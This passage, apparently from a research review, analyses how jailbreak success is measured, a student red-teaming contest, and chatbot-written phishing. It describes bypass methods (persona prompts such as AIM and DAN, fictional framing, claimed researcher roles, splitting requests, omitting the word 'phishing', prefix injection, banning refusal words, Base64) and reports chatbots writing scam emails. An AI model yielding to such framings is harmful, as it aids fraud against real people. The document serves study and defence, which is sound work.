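Each model produced 107,250 replies, too many to read by hand, so Shen and colleagues used ChatGLM, one of the six models they were testing, as the judge. They showed it a question and a reply and asked whether the reply answered the question. Without further guidance, ChatGLM marked far too many replies as successes. On 400 replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found 98.7% of the real successes, but only 60.2% of the replies it marked as successes had answered the question.

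Adding 15 labelled examples to the judge's instructions made it much more accurate, and it then agreed with the human labels 89.8% of the time. It found 92.4% of the real successes, and 90.9% of its "yes" verdicts were correct. These two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the judge overstated the success rate on that sample by only about 2% (0.924 / 0.909 ≈ 1.02). The error could be larger for some classes or prompts, but mistakes of this size cannot explain a rise from 0.7% to 63.2%.

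A more serious problem is that a reply can answer a question and still be useless. Shen and colleagues quote a reply that a "Toxic" prompt produced to a question about unexplained joint pain. It swears at the user and recommends painkillers or possibly cutting off the arms. The reply answers the question with bad medical advice, but it is unclear what a malicious user would have gained from it.

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because they thought much of the field was counting such replies as successes. They criticized the question set from *Do Anything Now*, which includes "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" but lists no symptoms, so no model could give a real answer. After screening, they still took about a tenth of their own 313 requests from that set. The leading models had to refuse every request, and each had to be specific enough for a person to check the answer and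 easy enough for someone with internet access to answer well within an hour.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" uses a persona reply as its example of an empty jailbreak. Asked for help with a cruel scheme against classmates, the chatbot says in character that it loves unusual requests and is happy to oblige, then repeats the user's question in pieces. Two other automated graders counted this as a complete jailbreak, while the StrongREJECT grader scored it zero. Persona prompts are especially likely to produce this sort of reply because the user asks for a defiant manner as well as an answer, and the chatbot can supply the manner more easily.

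The human check on StrongREJECT was an early sign of how inflated published rates were. Souly and colleagues gathered 17 jailbreaks from social media and earlier research, including some from JailbreakChat, and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. So few worked that the sample would have contained hardly any harmful answers, and the researchers had to add Dolphin, a model its makers had trained not to refuse.

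They then ran 37 jailbreaks on three models with the full set of requests. On OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024), only two had an average score above 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. The two strongest methods, PAIR and PAP, both used a second language model to write the attack. PAIR keeps revising the request until the target gives a useful answer, and PAP rewrites it using persuasion techniques. Most of the other jailbreaks scored well below the rates reported in the papers that introduced them.

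The same experiment gives little reason to think the models were safe. A typical jailbreak was much weaker than advertised, but an attacker who tried all 37 on each request and kept the best result would still get nearly everything they asked for, with average scores of 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama 3.1 70B.

Souly and colleagues suspected that the answers were poor because jailbreaks make a model less capable as well as more willing. They tested this on Dolphin, which answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so unwillingness could not explain any drop in quality. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in the other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also put 171 harmless multiple-choice exam questions inside the same jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o. Again, the jailbreaks that prevented the most refusals tended to reduce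 the number of correct answers the most.

They thought jailbreaks that disguise the request in an unusual encoding damaged the answer most. A persona prompt leaves the request in ordinary language, so it may do less damage. But many DAN and Developer Mode prompts tell the chatbot to make something up when it doesn't know, which can also produce a poor answer. StrongREJECT might not detect this, because its formula gives higher scores to specific, convincing replies and has no separate term for truth.

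People disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak partly because they use success rates for different purposes. A developer checking whether safety training held up should worry about any reply in which the chatbot agrees to help, even if the help is worthless, because a more capable model might agree and give useful help. Someone estimating the damage jailbreaks cause needs to know whether the replies are useful. The rates in *Do Anything Now* come closer to measuring whether the chatbot agreed to help. They are good evidence that role-play prompts stopped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from refusing in early 2023, but much weaker evidence of what anyone could have done with the replies.

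A high StrongREJECT score does not show that a jailbreak gave its user anything new, because the benchmark deliberately includes only requests that someone could answer well after an hour of searching online.

### A contest between students and a chatbot

The tests described so far sent fixed prompts automatically. *Guarding the Guardrails* reports what happened when people could improvise. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English. They worked mostly in Italian and could continue a conversation after a refusal. Their nine tasks included drawing out biased statements or information that could cause physical harm, and getting the model to reveal a hidden word.

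The contest produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded (13.6%). The researchers labelled each one with all the techniques it used:

| Technique family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
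| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Role-play was still the first thing many people tried, more than two years after DAN. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 51.0% of the conversations. Within that category, people combined role-play in the narrow sense with other techniques 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the role was another AI.

The family's success rate of 15.1% is more than twice the rate for conversations without any technique, but it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to role-play. The students chose their own methods, so they may have used plain requests and fictional ones for different tasks. Most conversations also mixed several techniques. *Do Anything Now* tested each question both with and without the wrapper, which makes the wrapper's effect much easier to isolate.

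The students used DAN prompts in 22 conversations and succeeded in 7 (31.8%). *Guarding the Guardrails* ranks DAN as the most effective combination of techniques after excluding one unusually easy task. But 22 conversations is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 16% to 53%. Some of the attempts were aimed at revealing the hidden word or the text of the system message, which harms nobody.

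Prefix injection, which includes telling the chatbot how to begin its reply, succeeded 31.1% of the time, about as often as DAN. Giving an innocent reason for the request, such as academic research, was the only technique that featured in at least one success on each of the nine tasks. It needs no rebellious character, so a filter that looks for persona prompts would have little to detect.

Minerva-7B is a small university model, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. The study is better evidence of what people do when asked to break a chatbot.

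### One attempt and many

The students averaged about three adversarial prompts per conversation, so their success rates fall between those for a single attempt and a persistent attacker. Nguyen and colleagues separated these two cases more carefully in 2026. They used 50 harmful requests, and their role-play attack was DeepInception, the nested science-fiction prompt. The rates below come from the judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. A request counts as a success if that judge passed at least one reply to it.

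| Model | Form of request | Replies per request | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | Plain | 1 | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B | DeepInception | 1 | 30% |
| Llama 2-7B | Plain | 100 | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | Plain | 1 | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | DeepInception | 1 | 32% |
| Vicuna-7B | DeepInception | 5 | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 1 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepInception | 1 | 50% |

The effect of a single fictional prompt varied widely between models. On Vicuna, it added only four successes to the twelve from plain requests. On Qwen3-8B, the newest of the three, no plain requests succeeded, but half of the fictional ones did. A recent model can therefore reliably refuse plain requests and still often comply when a request is framed as fiction. But all three are small models that anyone can download, and Nguyen and colleagues say their results cannot establish how deployed systems behave.

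On Llama 2, sending each plain request 100 times succeeded for more requests than using DeepInception once. One of the researchers read the replies to the plain requests and informally estimated their success rate at about 42%, compared with the judge's 50%. A fair test of a jailbreak that gets 100 attempts would also give the plain request 100 attempts.

On Vicuna, generating five replies per request instead of one raised DeepInception's success rate from 32% to 66%. If every request had the same 32% chance on each try, five independent tries would have succeeded 1 − 0.68⁵ = 85% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that some requests succeed within a few tries, while others keep failing however often the user sends the same story.

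The number of attempts can also affect which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception with a method that keeps rewording the request. When the rewording method could collect up to 25 replies and DeepInception only one, rewording scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. When each could collect at most five, DeepInception scored 66% and rewording 16%. The second comparison also gave the rewording method fewer starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers ran each experiment once and do not claim statistical significance.

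A chatbot user can ask for another reply with little effort, so Vicuna's 66% is a better guide than its 32% for a user who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

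## Phishing text from chatbots, and whether it deceives people

A phisher may not need role-play to get a chatbot's help, because they can describe the message they want without saying what it is for. GPT-3.5 answered most of Shen and colleagues' fraud questions inside a jailbreak prompt and almost none without one, but those questions made the wrongdoing obvious.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, tried plain and disguised requests on OpenAI's models, including ChatGPT. They wrote five scenarios each for phishing, other scams, hate speech, conspiracy theories and fake product endorsements. They counted a request as successful if it triggered none of OpenAI's three safeguards: a filter on prompts, a filter on outputs, and training that made the model give useless replies to malicious requests.

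| Form of request | Phishing | Other scams | Hate speech and conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Sensitive words disguised | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Simulator prompt, with the request in pieces | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Scene in a novel | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

Requests for hate speech worked only when disguised, while requests for scams worked without any disguise. Kang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may not have considered the scam requests malicious. For phishing, setting the request in a novel worked in two more of the five scenarios. Their printed examples describe an email that asks for a card number or a social security number, but do not call it phishing.

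Kang and colleagues' simulator prompt split up the request and asked for the output of an invented model with no filters. It dates from February 2023, a month before Albert used the same combination on GPT-4. The simulator prompt failed in one phishing scenario where the prompt about a novel worked, but five scenarios are too few to rank the two methods. OpenAI blocked many of the prompts after Kang and colleagues reported them, but modified versions still got through.

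### Requests that don't mention phishing

ChatGPT refused requests that used the word "phishing". Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, ran into this when they asked GPT-4 to write an email for an experiment on university students. In the first quarter of 2023, ChatGPT would help once they explained, truthfully, that they were researchers with an ethical purpose. After an update it refused researchers too, so they asked for the same email under a harmless name and got it.

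The email offered students a gift card for a coffee chain, as a real marketing email might. Heiding and colleagues argue that a chatbot could not reliably refuse to write such emails without also refusing much ordinary marketing work.

The same thing happened a year later with newer models. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that most models refused an explicit request for a phishing email, but that leaving out the word "phishing" got past most of those refusals. Their system also used GPT-4o to search the web for information about each target, which the model never refused to do.

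Another approach is to split the job into harmless-looking pieces. In *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023), Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard, mostly for building phishing websites. The chatbots refused to build one when asked outright, so three computer science students asked separately for parts that have ordinary uses, such as a page layout or a login form. The page design took eight or nine prompts on average, and each remaining function took a few more. All four chatbots eventually produced every type of phishing site in the study, without a jailbreak. How much security training a student had made little difference, but all three had technical skills that many fraudsters lack.

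For emails, Saha Roy and colleagues started with 2,109 real phishing messages from a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. They had GPT-4 write a prompt for each message that would produce something similar, then gave those prompts to the four chatbots. The example prompt they print presents the situation as hypothetical and asks for a subscription notice in the usual style of a streaming service. This framing is slightly fictional, but the prompt includes no character and no claim that any rules are suspended.

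### Nine kinds of manipulation

Chen and colleagues, whose survey supplied the four parts of a phishing message, based it on 56 core papers. They sort the methods in those papers into nine kinds, according to what the attacker controls. An attack can combine several kinds, but their overview files each paper under its main one, which gives these counts:

| What the attacker controls | Example | Papers |
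|---|---|---|
| Task | Asking outright for a phishing email | 2 |
| Role and framing | Claiming a profession or a research purpose | 1 |
| Context | Describing a scenario or a group of recipients | 8 |
| Target information | Adding facts about one recipient | 6 |
| Interaction | Splitting the request across several turns | 3 |
| Output properties | Having the model reword a message to avoid filters | 3 |
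| Communication | Having the model hold a live phone conversation | 3 |
| Workflow | Automating the search for prompts or better messages | 4 |
| Model | Training a model on phishing messages | 5 |

Role-play is the main method in only one of these 35 papers. Most of the others are about message content or producing messages in bulk, and assume that some model will write them. Perhaps role-play is too easy to be worth a paper, since Chen and colleagues give it the lowest of their five difficulty ratings. Some role-play is also filed under other methods. *AbuseGPT*, a study of text-message scams, relied on the AIM role-play prompt but is listed under interaction.

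The counts reflect what researchers chose to study, so they say little about what fraudsters do.

### Authorized roles and lawless characters

Most personas in the JailbreakChat collection were characters without ethics, but the roles that Chen and colleagues describe in the phishing literature are respectable. The prompt casts the chatbot as a security expert, or the user claims to be a researcher. Their explanation is that models tend to help when a task seems authorized. Such a prompt describes a workplace where the rule against writing phishing text would not apply, instead of telling the model to break that rule.

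One member asks the film club's chatbot to play a retired usher who ignores the ban on spoilers. Another says she writes the content warnings for the printed programme and needs to know whether the dog survives. The club would want the chatbot to refuse the first member but might well want it to help the second, and the chatbot cannot check whether she is telling the truth.

Phishing suits the second approach unusually well because companies commission fake phishing emails to train or test their staff, and these emails can match a real attack word for word.

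A lawless character also has drawbacks for a phisher. It makes the request look improper, which a safety-trained model can recognize. It may also give the text the wrong tone, because many persona prompts from 2023 demanded profanity or a villain's manner, while a fake bank notice has to be as dull as a real one. A user can ask the character for a dull notice, but then the persona adds nothing to the text.

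Requests can also fail when the user claims a respectable role. ChatGPT stopped complying in 2023 when given the researchers' explanation, apparently after an update. A developer can train a model to refuse users who say they are studying phishing, because the claim itself mentions phishing, but a request for only a payroll reminder contains no such claim.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) is the best recent test of these framings. Heiding and Lermen sent each of six models 40 prompts about scams on older people, ten in each of four categories. Direct prompts asked for phishing by name. "Roleplay authority" prompts claimed to come from a government-funded university researcher. "No context" prompts described a message, such as a plea for money from a grandchild in trouble, without mentioning any criminal purpose. The last category told the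 model that its safety filters were off, much like the release claim in a persona prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least often. The other four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each complied with at least seven of the ten prompts in at least one category.

Heiding and Lermen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge the replies, with instructions to count a phishing message as a jailbreak even if it came with a disclaimer. That rule is sensible for the direct prompts, but the results are harder to interpret for the "no context" ones. A real grandchild might ask for help with the same message, so a model that writes it has not necessarily overridden any safety training. The test also included no openly lawless character, so it can't show whether a respectable role works better than AIM on the same models.

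Some chatbots wrote phishing text without any framing. Heiding and Lermen quote a request that told Meta AI outright that the aim was to scam people for money, and Meta AI wrote the email without a warning.

They worked with the news agency Reuters, whose reporters tried similar requests on the consumer chatbots. According to Newser's *Reuters Asked AI Bots to Scam the Elderly. They Obliged* (2025), the bots could refuse at first and then help a user who claimed to be researching a novel, or who just added "Please help". The novel is a fictional pretext, but the success of a polite second request suggests some of the first refusals were weak.

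### Personas and simulators on text-message scams

The AIM prompt worked for phishing in at least one documented case. Shibli, Pritom and Gupta, in *AbuseGPT* (2024), studied phishing by text message on the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they asked for a scam message directly, and ChatGPT refused. After they used AIM, copied from a public collection, and continued the conversation, ChatGPT gave them guidance on writing such messages, example texts and some less common themes. It also named software tools and suggested web addresses resembling those of well-known brands.

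It is a little surprising that AIM still worked, since most of Shen and colleagues' prompts failed on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. But the ChatGPT website, which Shibli and colleagues used, may have run a different version, or AIM may have been one of the exceptions.

AIM may not have been necessary, though. Shibli and colleagues first asked ChatGPT an indirect question about scam messages without a jailbreak, and it supplied themes. They asked their later questions only with AIM, so the study cannot show how much of the material depended on the persona.

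The same prompt failed on Bard, which replied that it was only a language model and lacked the necessary abilities. A "GPT-4 Simulator" prompt did get an answer, which Bard presented as the output of some code. This fits the idea that a simulator prompt can work where a persona fails, but it is a single case. Shibli and colleagues report no success rates and did not test the messages on people. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI*, Mishra, Varshney and Singh (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini refused DAN prompts.

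### A detector for phishing prompts

Saha Roy and colleagues also tried to catch phishing requests before the chatbot answers them. They trained RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, to sort prompts into phishing and harmless. For emails, the phishing examples were the 2,109 prompts that GPT-4 had derived from real attacks. GPT-4 derived the same number of harmless prompts from the public archive of staff emails from Enron, an American energy company. The researchers trained the detector on 70% of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

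The classifier labeled 94% of the email prompts correctly. It detected 93% of the phishing prompts, and 95% of the prompts it flagged were phishing. Its accuracy was 92% on prompts written by Claude and 96% on prompts written by Bard, which were not in its training data.

Half of the test prompts were for phishing, a far higher share than a real chatbot receives. The published figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 4.9% of the harmless prompts. If, hypothetically, one email request in every 1,000 were for phishing, then out of 100,000 requests the detector would catch 93 of the 100 phishing ones and wrongly flag about 4,900 of the others. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

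The harmless examples may also have made the task too easy. They were emails between Enron staff about office business, while the phishing messages imitated companies writing to their customers. A detector could separate the two by topic without learning much about intent. A harder test would include genuine notices about expired subscriptions and failed payments.

A request for a phishing website can be split across several prompts, none of which looks suspicious alone. To catch these requests, the researchers had the detector read each new prompt together with all the earlier ones in the conversation. Its accuracy rose from 94% on separate prompts to 96% on these growing sequences. This addresses splitting as long as the user keeps all the pieces in one conversation.

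### Fluent text and successful deception

Most of the research so far measures whether a chatbot produced a message that looks like phishing. Saha Roy and colleagues scored their emails on automatic measures, including how closely the wording matched the human originals, and GPT-4 did best. Kang and colleagues report ratings of how convincing the messages were, in which ChatGPT averaged 4.42 and the original GPT-3 averaged 1.66. The ratings show how much instruction training had improved the writing. But a convincing message can still fail if it reaches someone who has no account with the bank it names.

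Chen and colleagues found that few of the papers they reviewed measured what an attacker wants, such as clicks, disclosed passwords or payments, and they consider this gap the main weakness of the field. Even studies with human participants often only ask whether a message seems credible or whether an AI wrote it. A person can correctly guess that an AI wrote a message and still believe it, since honest companies use AI too.

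*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared spear phishing emails written by language models with real ones. Spear phishing targets a particular person using facts about them. One group rated three AI-written emails, and another rated three real ones from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection. Both groups also saw two harmless emails. Chen and colleagues summarize the finding as lower suspicion of the AI-written emails. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not send the emails to real targets, so the study measured suspicion rather than behaviour.

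Click trials come closer to deception. The researchers send participants a message with a link and record who follows it. Heiding and various colleagues have run three:

| Trial | Source of the email | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, 112 people at a university | Existing phishing email | 19–28% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| 2023 | People following design rules | 69–79% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 combined with those rules | 43–81% |
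| 2024, 101 people, recruited mainly through universities | Adapted spam email | 12% |
| 2024 | Human experts | 54% |
| 2024 | AI alone | 54% |
| 2024 | AI with human checks | 56% |
| 2025, 108 older volunteers | Five chatbots | 11% |

### The trials of 2023 and 2024

In the 2023 trial, Heiding and colleagues told participants to expect marketing emails and did not mention phishing. The emails offered a gift card, and anyone who ignored the first one received it again three days later. Under the design rules, known as the V-Triad, a message should be credible, relevant to the recipient and similar to what the recipient usually sees.

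The ranges come from two ways of counting. The lower figure appears to be a percentage of everyone in the group, including people who may never have opened the email. The higher one is a percentage of active participants only, meaning those who clicked or who answered a later message from the researchers. That group includes everyone who clicked but leaves out anyone who read the email, distrusted it and ignored the later message. The true rate among people who saw the email probably lies between the two.

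This matters most for GPT-4 combined with the design rules. Its click rate rises from 43% to 81%, which implies that just over half of that group was active, compared with nearly nine tenths of the group that got the human-designed email. The combination did much worse than the human design when all recipients are counted, and slightly better when only active ones are. With about 28 people per group, the trial was too small to show which result is true.

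The human-designed email clearly beat the one from GPT-4 alone, but the two differed in more than their writing. The human-designed email named the students' university, while GPT-4 left the name out even though the researchers had asked it to tailor the offer to the university. A small correction to the request fixed this in the combined version.

By 2024, AI-written phishing emails had caught up with those written by experts. In a trial that year, they drew as many clicks as the experts' email and far more than the adapted spam. A program built by Heiding and colleagues searched the web for each participant, wrote a profile, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%.

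With about 25 people per group, one click changes the rate by four percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 4% to 30% for the spam and 35% to 71% for the AI. This is strong evidence that the AI did better than the spam, but only weak evidence that it matched the experts, because the true rates for AI and experts could easily differ by 20 points in either direction.

The change since 2023 reflects more than progress in the models. The AI emails in 2024 drew on research about each recipient, while in 2023 the whole group got the same offer. The 2024 experts wrote one email about research jobs for everyone in their group, so the comparison was between personalized AI emails and a well-made but generic human one. In the survey afterwards, about 40% of those who got an AI email mentioned the personal details as a reason for trusting it, compared with about 20% of those who got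 the experts' email.

### The test with older volunteers

The 2025 trial is the most relevant to jailbreaks because its emails were produced with the same kinds of request used to test refusals. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025, opens with one of the emails, an invitation to learn about an invented charity for lonely old people.

Heiding and Lermen recruited 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California and sent each of them between one and three emails. Twelve people clicked a link, which is 11%. Per email the rate was lower, with 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5%. The emails from Meta AI drew 8 clicks out of 91, Grok's 3 out of 83 and Claude's 1 out of 22. The 40 from DeepSeek and the 33 from ChatGPT drew none. (These counts add up to 269, so one of them must be slightly off.)

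The test was too small to rank the chatbots by these numbers. According to a reprint of the Reuters report in the trade journal Carrier Management (2025), it used nine emails, five of which drew clicks. Each chatbot therefore contributed only one or a few emails, with different stories, and a good story could account for most of a chatbot's clicks. Claude and GPT-5 were the most reluctant to help in the refusal tests, but that doesn't indicate how persuasive their emails are when they do help.

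Heiding and Lermen don't describe a comparison group that got ordinary phishing emails, so the 11% click rate can't show whether the chatbots made the emails more effective. It also isn't evidence that older people are harder to fool than the students who clicked 54% of the time, because the AI had researched each student beforehand. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which Heiding and Lermen think made them more careful than usual.

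In all three trials, a click led to an explanation or a survey, and nobody lost money or a password. Heiding and Lermen call the people who clicked "compromised", but a real attacker would still have had to get money or information from them. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment.

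Experiments with phone calls give stronger evidence that people disclose information. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which a language model supplied personalized scripts and live dialogue for the calls. About half of the people targeted gave away sensitive information, and a third did so despite a clear warning.

None of the click trials tested whether a jailbreak changes how well a message deceives. Such a test would compare emails from the same model on the same theme, some produced by a plain request and others by a persona prompt. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make answers worse, so emails from a persona prompt might well deceive fewer people. The researchers who got the highest click rates used a plain request.

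### Cost per message

Kang and colleagues estimate that a scam message costs between $0.0064 and $0.016 when OpenAI's models write it, and up to $0.10 when a person does. By these figures, the models were roughly 6 to 16 times cheaper. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the human figure comes from a 2007 source and neither estimate covers sending the messages or collecting the money.

Automation saves more when each message requires research. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on four targets, taking 23 minutes to research each one and 10 minutes to write the email. Their program did both tasks for about four cents. Checking the AI's work took a person under three minutes per message, and most corrections changed only a word or two.

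Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued early on that the real danger, which click experiments miss, is that a single scammer could run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. The first email would not need to be better than a human's, as long as the model could keep the conversation going with everyone who replied. Most of the model's replies would look like ordinary correspondence, so it would have little reason to refuse to write them.

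### Criminal use

Criminals use chatbots for fraud. Heiding and Lermen report that a parallel Reuters investigation documented people who were abducted to scam compounds in Southeast Asia and made to use language models on victims. They also cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and similar work at Anthropic. Both companies found their cases by monitoring accounts. OpenAI's count does not separate phishing from other misuse or show whether the users needed a jailbreak.

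The available figures on the scale of the problem are much less specific:

- According to Heiding and Lermen, Americans aged 60 and over reported nearly $4.9 billion in losses from online fraud to the FBI in 2024. This covers online fraud of every kind, with or without AI.
- Reports of phishing to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, by the figures in Heiding and colleagues' 2024 paper. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of that period predates it.
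- Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed.
- They also cite more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models.

The last two figures are hard to reconcile if both measure the same activity. If most phishing now involves AI, losses from AI phishing should be far above $10.3 million. Most likely, victims rarely know how a message was written, so few reports mention AI. "Signs of AI use" could also mean anything from a scam written entirely by a chatbot to a translation or a corrected sentence.

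A widely used click rate for AI-enabled phishing may come from a research trial rather than from criminal campaigns. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that gives AI-enabled phishing operations a click rate of up to 54%, compared with about 12% for traditional campaigns. The 2024 trial by Heiding and colleagues found the same two rates. If the report took them from that trial, they come from about 50 people at American universities and are not separate evidence from the field.

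Even a perfect count of AI-written phishing emails would not show how many came from jailbreaks, because different methods could produce identical emails. A fraudster could have asked for a customer notice, split the job into parts, claimed to train bank staff, used the AIM role-play prompt, or run an open model with no safety training. Only the record of the conversation would show which method the fraudster used, and no company has that record if the fraudster ran an open model on their own computer.

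## Conflicting goals and gaps in safety training

The jailbreak prompts that got GPT-3.5 to answer Shen and colleagues' fraud questions contained no information about fraud, so the model must already have been able to answer them. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails to prevent such answers, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization. According to *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), much research has since targeted both.

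### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use. A competing-objectives jailbreak makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or continuing the text implausibly.

In one method that Wei and colleagues tested, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic sentence and then answer the question. They suggest that the model writes the sentence because it is harmless and developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions, and that it then carries on with an answer because refusals rarely follow such sentences in pretraining text.

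Another method forbids the model to use apologies, disclaimers or the usual words of refusal. If the model follows these rules, it is less likely to begin with the tokens that normally open a refusal. Once it has begun another way, a full answer is a more natural continuation than an abrupt switch to refusing.

In the film club, a member might ask the chatbot to play the retired usher and to start with "I remember that last reel well". No club rule forbids that sentence, but an usher who says it in a story would rarely then refuse to go on.

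### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to handle an unusual kind of request without learning to refuse harmful versions of it. Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 learned to read Base64 from its pretraining text, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that form.

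If the film club used only English examples to train its chatbot to refuse questions about endings, a member who asked in Welsh might get an answer. This can happen even when the chatbot's goals do not conflict, because the refusal training did not cover questions in Welsh.

Wei and colleagues describe DAN and similar prompts mainly as cases of competing objectives. But a long story about an amoral adviser may also be unlike anything in the model's safety training. A single persona prompt could exploit both the competing objectives and the gap in training, and its success alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

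### A model of refusal odds

A standard result about reinforcement learning makes the difference between the two hypotheses clearer. Developers usually reward a model for good replies while penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the distribution π over replies *y* that maximizes

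$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward and β sets the price of departing from the reference model. At the maximum, *r* − β log(π/π_ref) has the same value for every reply. Solving for π gives the form that Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, use:

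$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(*r*/β).

Suppose every reply is either a refusal or a harmful answer, and all replies of one kind earn the same reward. Then the odds of refusing after training equal the reference odds times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward for refusing minus the reward for a harmful answer.

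| Situation | Reference probability of refusing | Reward gap | Refusals after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.20 | 4β | 93% |
| Wrapper that makes refusal an unlikely continuation | 0.002 | 4β | 10% |
| Wrapper that safety training didn't cover | 0.20 | 1β | 40% |

For the plain request, the reference odds of refusal are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by exp(4), about 54.6, gives odds of 13.6 to 1, or a 93% chance of refusal. The second row shows competing objectives. The reward favours refusal as strongly as before, but the story makes refusal a hundred times less likely in the reference model. The reward gap is too small to make up the difference; it would have to be about 8.8β to restore the 93% chance. The third row shows mismatched generalization. Refusal is as likely in the reference model as it was for the plain request, but little of the learned preference for it carries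 over to the unfamiliar prompt.

This is a simplified model. Real training doesn't reach the exact maximum, developers train in several rounds, and one wrapper can change both numbers at once.

Xie and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to a reward that ranks a harmful reply above a harmless one, either because people's preference labels contained errors or because the reward didn't generalize to prompts outside the training data. The third row is a milder version of this failure to generalize. But the second row shows that a jailbreak can succeed about 90% of the time even when the reward ranks the replies correctly. In that case, the gap between the replies' rewards would also have to grow.

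The formula also implies that training with finite rewards can't remove a harmful answer completely, since exp(*r*/β) is always above zero. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) make a more general argument from a similar idea in *Mission Impossible*. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query, the wording around it. A jailbreak changes the query and keeps the harmful concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that safety training makes the harmful ones less likely without eliminating them. Under these and some further assumptions, they prove that jailbreaks can't be prevented. The proof only concerns whether a successful wording exists, so it doesn't explain why hobbyists found so many in a few months.

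### Thirty jailbreaks on three models

Wei and colleagues tested their hypotheses on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 between 26 April and 6 May 2023. Their first set had 32 harmful requests, half taken from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's attempts to break its models. The companies had used such examples in safety work, so the models should have been likely to refuse them. The researchers tried 30 methods on these requests, including a control that sent each request unchanged.

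They also had GPT-4 write a larger set of requests and kept the 317 that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly. They didn't look at this set until they had collected the replies, so they could not have fitted their attacks to it. They tested only the three strongest attacks on this set.

The researchers labelled every reply by hand. A success had to be harmful and on topic, and they put replies that neither refused nor met that standard in a separate "unclear" class. They didn't grade quality or accuracy. The table gives success rates on the 32 curated requests:

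| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
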